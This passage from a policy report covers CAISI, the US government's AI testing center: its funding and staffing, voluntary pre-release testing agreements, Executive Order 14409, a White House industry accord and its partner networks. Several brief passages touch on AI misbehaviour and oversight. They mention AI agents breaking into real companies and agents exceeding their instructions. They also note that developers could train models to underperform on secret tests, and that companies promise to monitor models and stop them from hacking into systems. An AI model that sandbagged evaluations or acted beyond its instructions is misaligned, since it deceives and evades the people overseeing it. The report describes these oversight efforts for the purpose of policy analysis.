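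None of these figures measures actual spending. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the agency had $51.0 million for AI in FY2025 but committed only $38.2 million. It carried most or all of the rest into FY2026, when it planned to commit $70.0 million. The center's share of the uncommitted money is unconfirmed, but the gap suggests that NIST could not always commit its AI money to staff and contracts within the year.

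### The 2027 request and the cuts around it

NIST has published two totals for the center's FY2027 request. The budget submission gives $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. Gates and Szakal's later presentation, in June, gives $28.0 million. The difference comes from inflation. The submission adds $0.9 million to NIST's whole AI budget for rising costs before counting the center's increase, whereas the presentation counts the full $17.0 million rise in AI money as the center's.

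About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would fund research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This aim is political and far harder to measure than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

NIST planned 34 new posts, including researchers, evaluation scientists, data scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. It expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four, or about one a quarter, without it. By 2029, it expected those figures to rise to twelve and five. The number of reports is a weak measure of their quality.

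AI was the only NIST program for which the administration requested an increase. The laboratory account as a whole would fall about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The largest cut, $52.9 million, would come from fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement. Compared with inflation-adjusted budgets, quantum research would lose 32% and biotechnology 35%. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose about 5%.

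Some of these cuts could also affect the center. It tests models for biological and cyber risks, and the nearest experts it can ask for help are NIST's biologists and security researchers. The request would keep all 150 biotechnology posts, but with a third less money for pay, contracts, grants and equipment. The center could hire more specialists, but NIST's laboratories could have less time and equipment to share with it.

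### Where the 2027 appropriation stands

The House Appropriations Committee adopted its bill by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. Gates and Szakal list $725.4 million for the laboratory account in the House version, again excluding local projects. This is $3.8 million below the President's request, so the committee cut the account slightly more than he proposed. The amount it gave the center is unconfirmed. If the center kept the full $28.0 million, the other programs would have to absorb the extra $3.8 million cut.

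Senate appropriators released their version on 12 November 2026. It offers NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is well above the administration's $854 million for the whole agency, but the summary gives no separate figure for the center, so the Senate's amount for it is also unconfirmed. An increase for the center would put less strain on the other laboratories if NIST's total were larger, but a larger total would not guarantee an increase.

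The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps most programs at their FY2026 funding rates. Trump signed it on 2 September, and it expires on 11 December, Mondaq's *Washington's New Deadline* reported. Under such a law, agencies generally cannot start new work or receive increases unless Congress grants an exception.

Congress looks unlikely to settle the 2027 budget soon. By 24 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, take over in January and may want to renegotiate the amounts. The White House budget office has already sent Congress a list of exceptions for another stopgap, which would last until 31 March 2027. The examples of exceptions in Akin's *Stuffed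 Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) are for NASA and the military.

The center may therefore operate for half of FY2027 at roughly its FY2026 appropriation level, this time without the loan. NIST could still move money to it from the laboratories, but they are waiting for the same budget.

### How many people the money supports

By a rough calculation, increasing the center's budget from $10 million to $28 million would raise the number of staff it could fund from 22 to 74. This assumes that the center spends $2 million a year on computing and the rest on staff, at IFP's full cost of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. That figure is 1.8 times the assumed salary. IFP took the multiplier from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, so the figure leaves out research contracts and grants.

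The amount for computing is an assumption. IFP would set aside 8% of the cost of staff and overhead for computing, or about $0.7 million of a $10 million budget. The center might need much more if it ran long tests on many models, so the table also shows the result with $5 million for computing. The last row uses NIST's plan for the FY2027 increase, in which $16.1 million pays for 34 posts and all related costs, or about $472,000 per post.

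| Assumption | People at $10 million | People at $28 million |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 per person and $2 million for computing | 22 | 74 |
| $350,000 per person and $5 million for computing | 14 | 65 |
| $472,000 per post, including contracts and equipment | 21 | 59 |

The table's figure of 21 or 22 people at $10 million is close to Reich's estimate of the 2024 staff. Computing costs also affect staffing more when the budget is small. Raising computing costs from $2 million to $5 million would reduce the center's staff by more than a third at $10 million, but only by about an eighth at $28 million.

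NIST's plan assumes salaries of $143,913 for most of the technical posts and $169,279 for the more senior ones, below the $195,200 in IFP's plan. Pay and benefits make up less than a third of the first year's increase, partly because NIST expects to fill the posts gradually. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services, communications and equipment. If the center had to match IFP's figure to recruit staff, it would have to cut some of that spending or hire fewer people.

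### Britain and the larger proposals

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) puts the center's allocation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times the center's. The two ratios are compatible if Transformer used IFP's figure of $15 million for the center, which would make the British budget a little under $90 million. If it used $10 million, the British budget would be under $60 million and the two outlets would disagree. By either ratio, the British government spends several times as much on the same kind of work.

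IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That share is a weak basis for a budget, because the number of advanced models to test doesn't grow with the size of the country testing them. The absolute sums are a better guide to what a capable testing body costs.

IFP estimates that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year and that one able to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it would cost $84 million. The President's request is slightly above the $26 million. The limited version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. In the $84 million version, developing evaluations and standards is the largest item at $24.6 million, and monitoring the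 field and running the tests would cost $13.7 million. IFP notes that the administration prepared its request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed sums both below and above the President's request. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced his bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, which is less than the request, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

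Obernolte thinks the center actually needs "closer to $100 million a year". He proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. FedScoop reported that at a hearing in July, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and tied that need to recruiting testers. He did not endorse a figure in his exchange with Obernolte.

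By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers for more money and support for the center, according to the Associated Press, which did not report an amount. A developer has its own reasons to want a well-funded federal tester, such as faster tests. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations, including IFP, had asked House appropriators to increase NIST's AI funding, without naming an amount (ARI, 2026).

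### Could a small unit be enough?

There is a reasonable case that the center needs much less than $84 million, because it doesn't have to employ every expert a test requires. The Department of Energy has nuclear specialists and the Department of Homeland Security works on chemical and biological threats, so the center could design the AI side of a test and borrow experts from those departments for the rest. IFP itself expects such partnerships to reduce the number of staff the center needs. IFP also assigns few people to tests of general ability, because industry already does these well.

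Costs could also fall after the first few years. According to IFP, engineers could build most of the tests early and then move on to running them, since a finished test can last many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic for AI, because once every new model scores near the top of a test, the test no longer measures the differences between them and someone has to write a harder one.

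Borrowing experts also has limits, because the lending agency may recall them in an emergency when the center needs them too. Other agencies could pay the center for evaluations under the Economy Act, which lets federal agencies buy services from one another, but that income would depend on their budgets. IFP considers both this income and staff loans stopgaps.

The case for a small unit is strongest in chemistry, biology and nuclear weapons, where the government already employs experts. It is weaker in engineering, because few other agencies can lend people who set up a model, run it thousands of times and work out why it failed. With $10 million, the center can afford about twenty people for all of this work, with little left for computing. Sharing experts gives good reason to doubt that the center needs $84 million, but $10 million is still too little for the duties the administration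 has given it.

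## Testing agreements with AI developers

Five American developers have agreed to let the center test their AI models, up from two in January 2025. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in effect after the change of administration. By May 2026 the center had renegotiated them and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Every agreement is voluntary, and none of the texts appears to be public. The White House set up other ways of checking advanced models in 2026, but it gave the center little or no part in them.

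### The memoranda of August 2024

The AI Safety Institute announced its first two testing agreements, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what two parties intend to do together but is usually not a contract. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these two as not legally binding.

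Under the agreements described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's "major new models" before and after public release. It would work with the companies to research how to measure capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI.

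Formal access helps testers even after a model's release, when anyone can use it. Developers keep updating the models they sell, and a tester who examined an early version can check whether the fixes reached the public version.

The memoranda went further than the safety commitments that 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already made to the Biden administration. The memoranda allowed the government to review the models and work on them with the two companies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

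Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda. The announcement doesn't define a "major" model or set a minimum testing period. It also leaves open whether the institute would receive a model's weights or only connect to a copy on the company's servers, how long the memoranda would last and how either side could end them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer.

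The companies had their own reasons to sign. A developer that dislikes state rules has some interest in helping a federal tester succeed. Jackson reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, preferred national action at a time when California was considering its own AI safety bill, SB 1047.

### From the offer of a model to its release

A test under an agreement begins when a developer offers the center a model. The developer then arranges access. According to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the center a version with weaker safeguards than the public will get, or with none. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

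If a model refuses to help plan a cyberattack, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or is only declining to use it. The tester can use a version without safeguards to measure what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its filters, and the ordinary version to measure how hard those filters are to get around.

The center runs its tests, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies, and reports its findings to the developer. The developer then decides whether to fix the problems, delay the model or release it as it is. NIST calls the outcome "voluntary product improvements".

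NIST (2025) reported in September that CAISI had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI to find security flaws in the two companies' systems, and that both companies had published accounts of the resulting improvements. This is good evidence that findings reach the engineers who can act on them, but weaker evidence of how often they do act, because a company has little reason to write about advice it ignored.

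The 2024 memoranda were not binding, so either side could in principle withdraw at any time. The table shows the practical consequences.

| Step | The developer's way out | The center's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model | Keep it back, or offer it too late for a full test | Decline to test it, for instance for lack of staff |
| Giving access | Supply only the version with full safeguards | Refuse to test under those conditions |
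| Testing | Cut off access, if the model runs on the company's own servers | Stop early or test fewer risks |
| Reporting findings | None, once the center has its results | Withhold details, for instance classified ones |
| Release | Release the model without changes | None, because it cannot block a release |

The agreements' unpublished texts may contain notice periods or promises that make some of these steps harder. Confidentiality terms matter most after the tests, because government staff still know what they found even if a developer ends its cooperation. Unpublished clauses partly determine what those staff may tell Congress, other agencies or the public.

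### What happened to the agreements after June 2025

The institute's 2024 announcement tied the evaluations to Biden's executive order and to the companies' commitments to his administration. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the testing agreements did not legally depend on it and the work continued. In September 2025, three months after Lutnick recast the institute, NIST described security research with both original partners. The agreements therefore remained in effect, at least in practice, until the center replaced or amended them.

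NIST did not disclose the renegotiation until 5 May 2026, when it announced the three new agreements. It said these built on "previously announced partnerships", which the center had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. It did not name the partners. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* took the phrase to mean earlier partnerships with the three new signatories.

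MeriTalk is probably right, because the center had announced testing agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI. The date of the renegotiation is unconfirmed. The Action Plan came out in July 2025, so the final terms must date from between then and May 2026. The security work reported in September 2025 could fall under either the original or the renegotiated agreements.

Anthropic's agreement also survived a conflict with the government. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May the administration was planning to phase out government use of Anthropic's products within six months, and two lawsuits were unresolved, but the company was still one of the center's partners. Both sides seem to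 have valued testing enough to keep it separate from the dispute.

### Old terms and new

Without the texts, only NIST's two announcements allow a comparison of the terms.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Evaluation before release and assessment after it |
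| Main purpose | Research on capabilities and safety across a range of risks | National security, AI security and the state of international competition |
| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Often reduced or removed for testing |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Evaluators from other agencies | Not mentioned | May take part; regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce |
| UK AISI | Close collaboration on feedback to developers | Not mentioned |
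| Changes over time | Not mentioned | Drafted to allow a rapid response to new AI developments |

An announcement of a few paragraphs leaves a lot out, so "not mentioned" does not mean that the 2024 memoranda excluded something. For example, the institute could not have named the TRAINS Taskforce in August 2024 because it did not convene the group until that November. Similarly, the fact that NIST did not mention Britain in May 2026 does not show that the joint work had ended. Fox Business reported that Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time.

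The clearest change is in purpose. The 2024 announcement did not mention information about international competition, which is less useful to the developer than a list of security flaws. Government officials can use results from American models to assess Chinese ones. Microsoft, however, described its agreement more broadly than NIST did. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that the work would help reduce "large-scale public safety risks" as well as national security risks. Either the agreement's text is broader than NIST's description or Microsoft was describing what it hoped the agreement would achieve.

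Classified testing lets the center look for things it otherwise couldn't. Some questions about weapons are classified, as are some of the correct answers, so evaluators without a secure facility have to use harmless substitutes. Specialists from other agencies can write better questions and judge the answers. Classified testing also means that more officials see a developer's unreleased product, and the developer may never learn the full reasons for a finding.

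The flexibility clause could help either party. The center could add tests as new models bring new abilities, without taking time to renegotiate. But the same flexible wording might let a developer argue that it never promised a particular kind of access.

### Developers without a known agreement

Meta is the most important company missing from the agreements. In June 2026 the administration was pressing it to submit its models for review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on a New York Times account. The Times called Meta the only holdout among the major American developers. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). No report of a signature is known, so its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

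Amazon, which also develops its own models, is not among the five companies NIST has named. Its status is less clear than Meta's. Reporters who called Meta the only holdout either did not count Amazon as a major developer or knew of an unannounced arrangement.

Tom's Hardware had written in May that all five major American laboratories now took part. Its count left out Meta, which the administration evidently considered a major laboratory. If Meta publishes a model's weights, the center can test the model without an agreement, but by then nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

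### Five developers and forty evaluations

The number of named developers with testing agreements has grown from two to five. The addition of Google DeepMind matters most for coverage, because its models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of the field. The number of agreements is a weaker guide to how much access each developer gives, since a developer could sign and then share only some of its models, or share them only a few days before release.

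NIST also reported in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure shows that the agreements were in use, but NIST did not break it down by company, model, date or type of risk, so it is hard to interpret further.

The announcement mentions evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research before giving a total of "more than 40 such evaluations", which may cover only the tests before release or all of these activities. It is also unclear whether the total includes the institute's 2024 work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, whether testing one model for cyber and biological risks counts as one evaluation or two, and whether evaluations of Chinese models are included. If they are, part of the total did not result from the agreements.

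Many of the 40 evaluations were probably short tests, or repeated an existing set of tests on a new model. Forty evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026 would be about two a month, or nearly four a month if the count started when the institute became CAISI in June 2025. A staff of about twenty could not have carried out a months-long study of every model at either rate.

Most of the results are not public, so anyone who wants to judge the testing by its output has only a few published reports. Developers may reasonably want secrecy for a model they have not announced, but that reason weakens after release, when describing a fixed flaw would do less harm. The growth from two developers to five has so far given the government more information, but not much more to the public.

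### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

In the same week as the new agreements, reports emerged that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. Tom's Hardware named Anthropic's Mythos model as the cause. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The review in the final version, which Trump signed on 2 June, was voluntary and limited to 30 days, down from 90.

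The text, published as Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only one kind of danger, which is a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. It sets up a process in several stages:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of this ability and a threshold for it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
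3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defenses before attackers have it.

The period of up to 30 days comes before the release to selected partners, and the public release may be later still. A developer could also offer much less than 30 days. Trump's order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement, so a developer can skip the process.

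The order does not mention the center. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and they must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. NIST is not among those the NSA director consults about designating a model. The center's staff could still advise through NIST's director, but the order assigns them no tests or decisions.

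The White House's AI cybersecurity order created a second channel for testing advanced models before release, with a different agency in charge. CAISI had announced three agreements for such testing four weeks earlier. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Ropes & Gray, overlooks those agreements when it describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in pre-release testing.

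Formally, NIST still assigns the center unclassified evaluations, while the NSA handles the classified cyber tests. The two channels overlap in practice, because the center also tests cyber skills and its new agreements support classified work. A developer with a very capable model might have to prepare two versions of it for two sets of officials. The center remains the main point of access for biological and chemical risks, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the NSA's threshold.

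The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished. It did not release the document, the measures the testers would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The center's role in the framework, if any, is therefore unknown.

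There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model to underperform on them and attackers could learn what the government fears most. Those reasons do not apply to basic facts such as who takes part, how long a review lasts and which agency does what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. That would give NIST a larger public role than the order does, though still not one in testing.

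### The September accord on outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". Meta signed the accord although it has no known agreement with the center, while Microsoft has an agreement with the center but did not sign the accord.

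The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company promised. The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and prevents them from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

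The first layer covers unintended behavior by American models, which the center's written duties do not mention. This risk was no longer theoretical, because AI agents had broken into real companies that summer. But the accord leaves the checking to the developers and the auditors they work with. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

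The center therefore has no assigned role. A company might ask it to be its outside evaluator, but it is unclear whether a government body would qualify. The job would also differ from the center's main work, which is testing what models can do. An auditor under the accord would examine whether a company's own controls work, which requires access to its staff, records and internal systems as well as the model.

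Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move away from government scrutiny and towards what Trump called "self-policing", the opposite direction from the June order. Both can operate together, since neither cancels the other. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose creation Trump announced on 4 October, may let industry establish a self-regulatory organization for safety and security. That organization could soon become the center's main partner in writing voluntary standards for the companies, or take over much of that work.

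### Who sets the terms

The main objection to voluntary access is that the developer controls the test. It chooses the model, the version and the date, and it can ignore the result. A company with a worrying model has the most to lose from an outside test and is free to avoid one. The Congressional Research Service raises the same problem with the June order. It warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Meta stayed outside the agreements for nearly two years after OpenAI and Anthropic joined.

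Because the terms of the agreements are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much access the center gets, which makes it harder to answer the objection that the access is voluntary. That objection would hardly matter if the center had thirty days with every major model, free of safeguards. If it had only three days with a model of the company's choice, the access would fall far short of what most people would expect from an "agreement."

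Defenders of the arrangement can reply that cooperation gets the center help that a legal demand might not. The developer's engineers have to prepare a model without safeguards, and testers often need their advice to get the best performance out of it. A company forced to cooperate could hand over only what the law specified and have its lawyers contest the rest. Congress would also have to define in advance which models the law covered and what access it required, whereas the center can adjust an agreement when a new kind of model appears. The frequent use of models with reduced safeguards and the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described support this argument.

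But no American law has compelled developers to submit models for this kind of testing, so nobody can show that compulsion would produce less cooperation. In the nearest precedent, Anthropic and OpenAI signed their voluntary agreements while the Biden administration was requiring developers to report safety test results, so a duty to report did not stop them from cooperating further. Congress could therefore require a minimum, such as a set number of days to test each of the most capable models, and leave the details to agreements. The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill, H.R. 6356, that would require certain models to undergo evaluation before release.

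The government can also put pressure on developers, even though the agreements are voluntary. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing includes a question for Congress about how such steps affect industry's compliance. It is unconfirmed whether a test by the center played any part in the decision. The threat of such an order may persuade a reluctant company to sign an agreement, but a company that has already signed may share less if it thinks a bad result could take its product off the market.

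## The consortium, the interagency taskforce and foreign partners

The center still has the three networks it built in 2024. The consortium of outside organizations published almost nothing from January 2025 until its relaunch in the summer of 2026. The TRAINS Taskforce of federal agencies has grown, and it is the most useful of the three for testing because it brings in specialists the center lacks. The international network of government institutes still meets and publishes, with Britain as its coordinator. In March 2026 the center gained two partners, a nonprofit and the government's purchasing agency.

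### The consortium's first two years

NIST invited organizations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the consortium started with about 200 members in 2024 and grew to about 280. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and could contribute expertise, products, data or models at their own expense.

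NIST had promised that the work would be "open and transparent". But in May 2026 FedScoop wrote that the agency had not shared any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, since at least one result is public. About 140 experts met in January 2025 to discuss how to classify the tools that AI agents use, and the center published its findings on 5 August in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*.

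The August document classifies tools in two ways. The first is by whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act. The second combines what a tool may do (only read, make limited changes or change things freely) with whether its surroundings are trusted. An agent that only reads the open internet therefore belongs in a different category from one that edits code in a trusted repository. Developers can use these categories to describe what an agent is able to do, but not to test it. The workshop took place in the month the administration changed, so it provides little evidence of what the consortium did afterwards.

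In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised CRADA. In it, NIST told the scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The agreement governs joint research, so a university could still study fairness in its own laboratories. The effect on the joint work is hard to trace because little of it was public. NIST did not apply the new wording consistently. The old FAQ page, which the agency updated on 5 June 2025, still gave the consortium's aim as a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI".

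### The relaunch of 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and announced six task groups.

| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | "Zero drafts", early versions of standards to hand over to private standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA program |
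| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Exchange of methods for measuring these risks |

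Only the chemical and biological group revives one from the old consortium. "Risks" and "bias" are still in the names of two groups, although the 2025 agreements had dropped safety and fairness. But BENGAL's stated goal, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis, is narrower than its name suggests. NIST also wants the consortium to promote the use of American AI systems, which has more to do with trade than with measurement.

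Most of the groups will write standards, templates and lists of research questions. None is assigned to test particular models for the center. The chemical and biological group could help most with testing, because its members may know which questions would reveal a dangerous capability.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their CRADA. By the end of July, NIST had sent drafts to all original members whose agreements were still active, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. The number who signed is unconfirmed. The membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries, including a few universities listed twice.

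If the earlier total of 280 is right, at least 90 former members are missing from the list, so at most about two-thirds of the old membership had returned by October. The number missing is probably higher, because NIST began reviewing new applicants in June and some of the listed organizations may be new. Some of the missing organizations may have let their agreements lapse long before, and others may still have been settling the amendment in October.

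The organizations that returned or joined include most of those a tester would want. All five developers with testing agreements are listed, as are Meta and Amazon, which have no known agreement. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which specialize in testing advanced models, are also members. Some groups concerned with discrimination are members despite the removal of fairness language, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, Black in AI and Queer in AI. NIST still encourages foreign organizations to apply. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, is the only federal agency listed.

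The amended CRADA allows members to make one prescribed public statement about the consortium, which includes a notice that NIST does not endorse any product, and to repost NIST's announcements. They must send anything else, such as an opinion article, to NIST for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval, but the rule also restricts a member who wants to report that a task group has never met or that NIST ignored its advice. Outsiders therefore depend on NIST for news of the consortium.

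NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that they had slowed or stopped. The first dated result came on 16 October, when the center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8 had commented on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

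That group, which deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, was not among the six announced in May. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, published in November, says that NIST still plans to convene the group. The NIST report that MeriTalk was summarizing also treats guidance like the October practices as a future project, so NIST probably wrote it before October.

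The comments are reasonable evidence that the consortium is working again on a subject close to the center's own testing. But they are a small contribution, and NIST can consult outsiders without a consortium. More than 400 people from industry, universities, civil society and government took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024 and chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members from outside the Commerce Department were:

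- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA;
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, among them Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as PNNL (2024) announced;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

Each agency was to lend experts, equipment and other resources. Together they would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The work was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

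This division of labor suits a small center because its engineers may not be able to tell whether an answer about nuclear material goes beyond what is in a textbook.

In May 2026 NIST added a note to its 2024 announcement saying that the taskforce had continued to expand and now included participants from more than 10 agencies. The growth is hard to measure because NIST has not named the newcomers and the count depends on what qualifies as an agency. The original announcement's summary named six bodies, but it listed the NSA separately from the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. If each national laboratory counted as an agency, the taskforce would have had more than ten members from the start.

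Evaluators from other agencies may also join the center's tests under the May 2026 testing agreements. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, says they join through the taskforce. NIST's announcement clearly links the taskforce only to the evaluators' feedback, so an agency might arrange to join a test directly with the center. Neither account gives the number of agency experts who have joined a test.

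The taskforce has no known publication of its own. That is weak evidence of inactivity for a body that handles weapons questions, and would be much stronger evidence for a consortium that promised to work in the open. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reported that the center wrote the October 2026 practices with the NSA and CISA, both founding members of the taskforce. This is some indirect evidence of cooperation, though the three agencies could have written the document together without the taskforce.

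Agencies can also work on AI outside the taskforce. Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA a leading role in classified cyber tests. In August, NIST signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy's Office of Science on AI work for the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up research with AI. The center gains less from chairing the taskforce if agencies do more of this work without the center.

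Even so, the TRAINS Taskforce probably adds more testing capacity than any other network. The center has a staff of about twenty, so even a few experienced weapons specialists would help it a lot, as long as their agencies can spare them.

### The international network

Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November, according to NIST. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

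After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the change from London, also named Britain as the network's coordinator. The old name no longer fitted either of the best-known members, since the American institute had lost "safety" from its title in June and the British one was by then the AI Security Institute.

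The network has continued to publish under its new name. In early 2026 it released a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, which software runs and scores with little human help. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presented this work ahead of the AI summit in India. The members later met in Seoul and produced another document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

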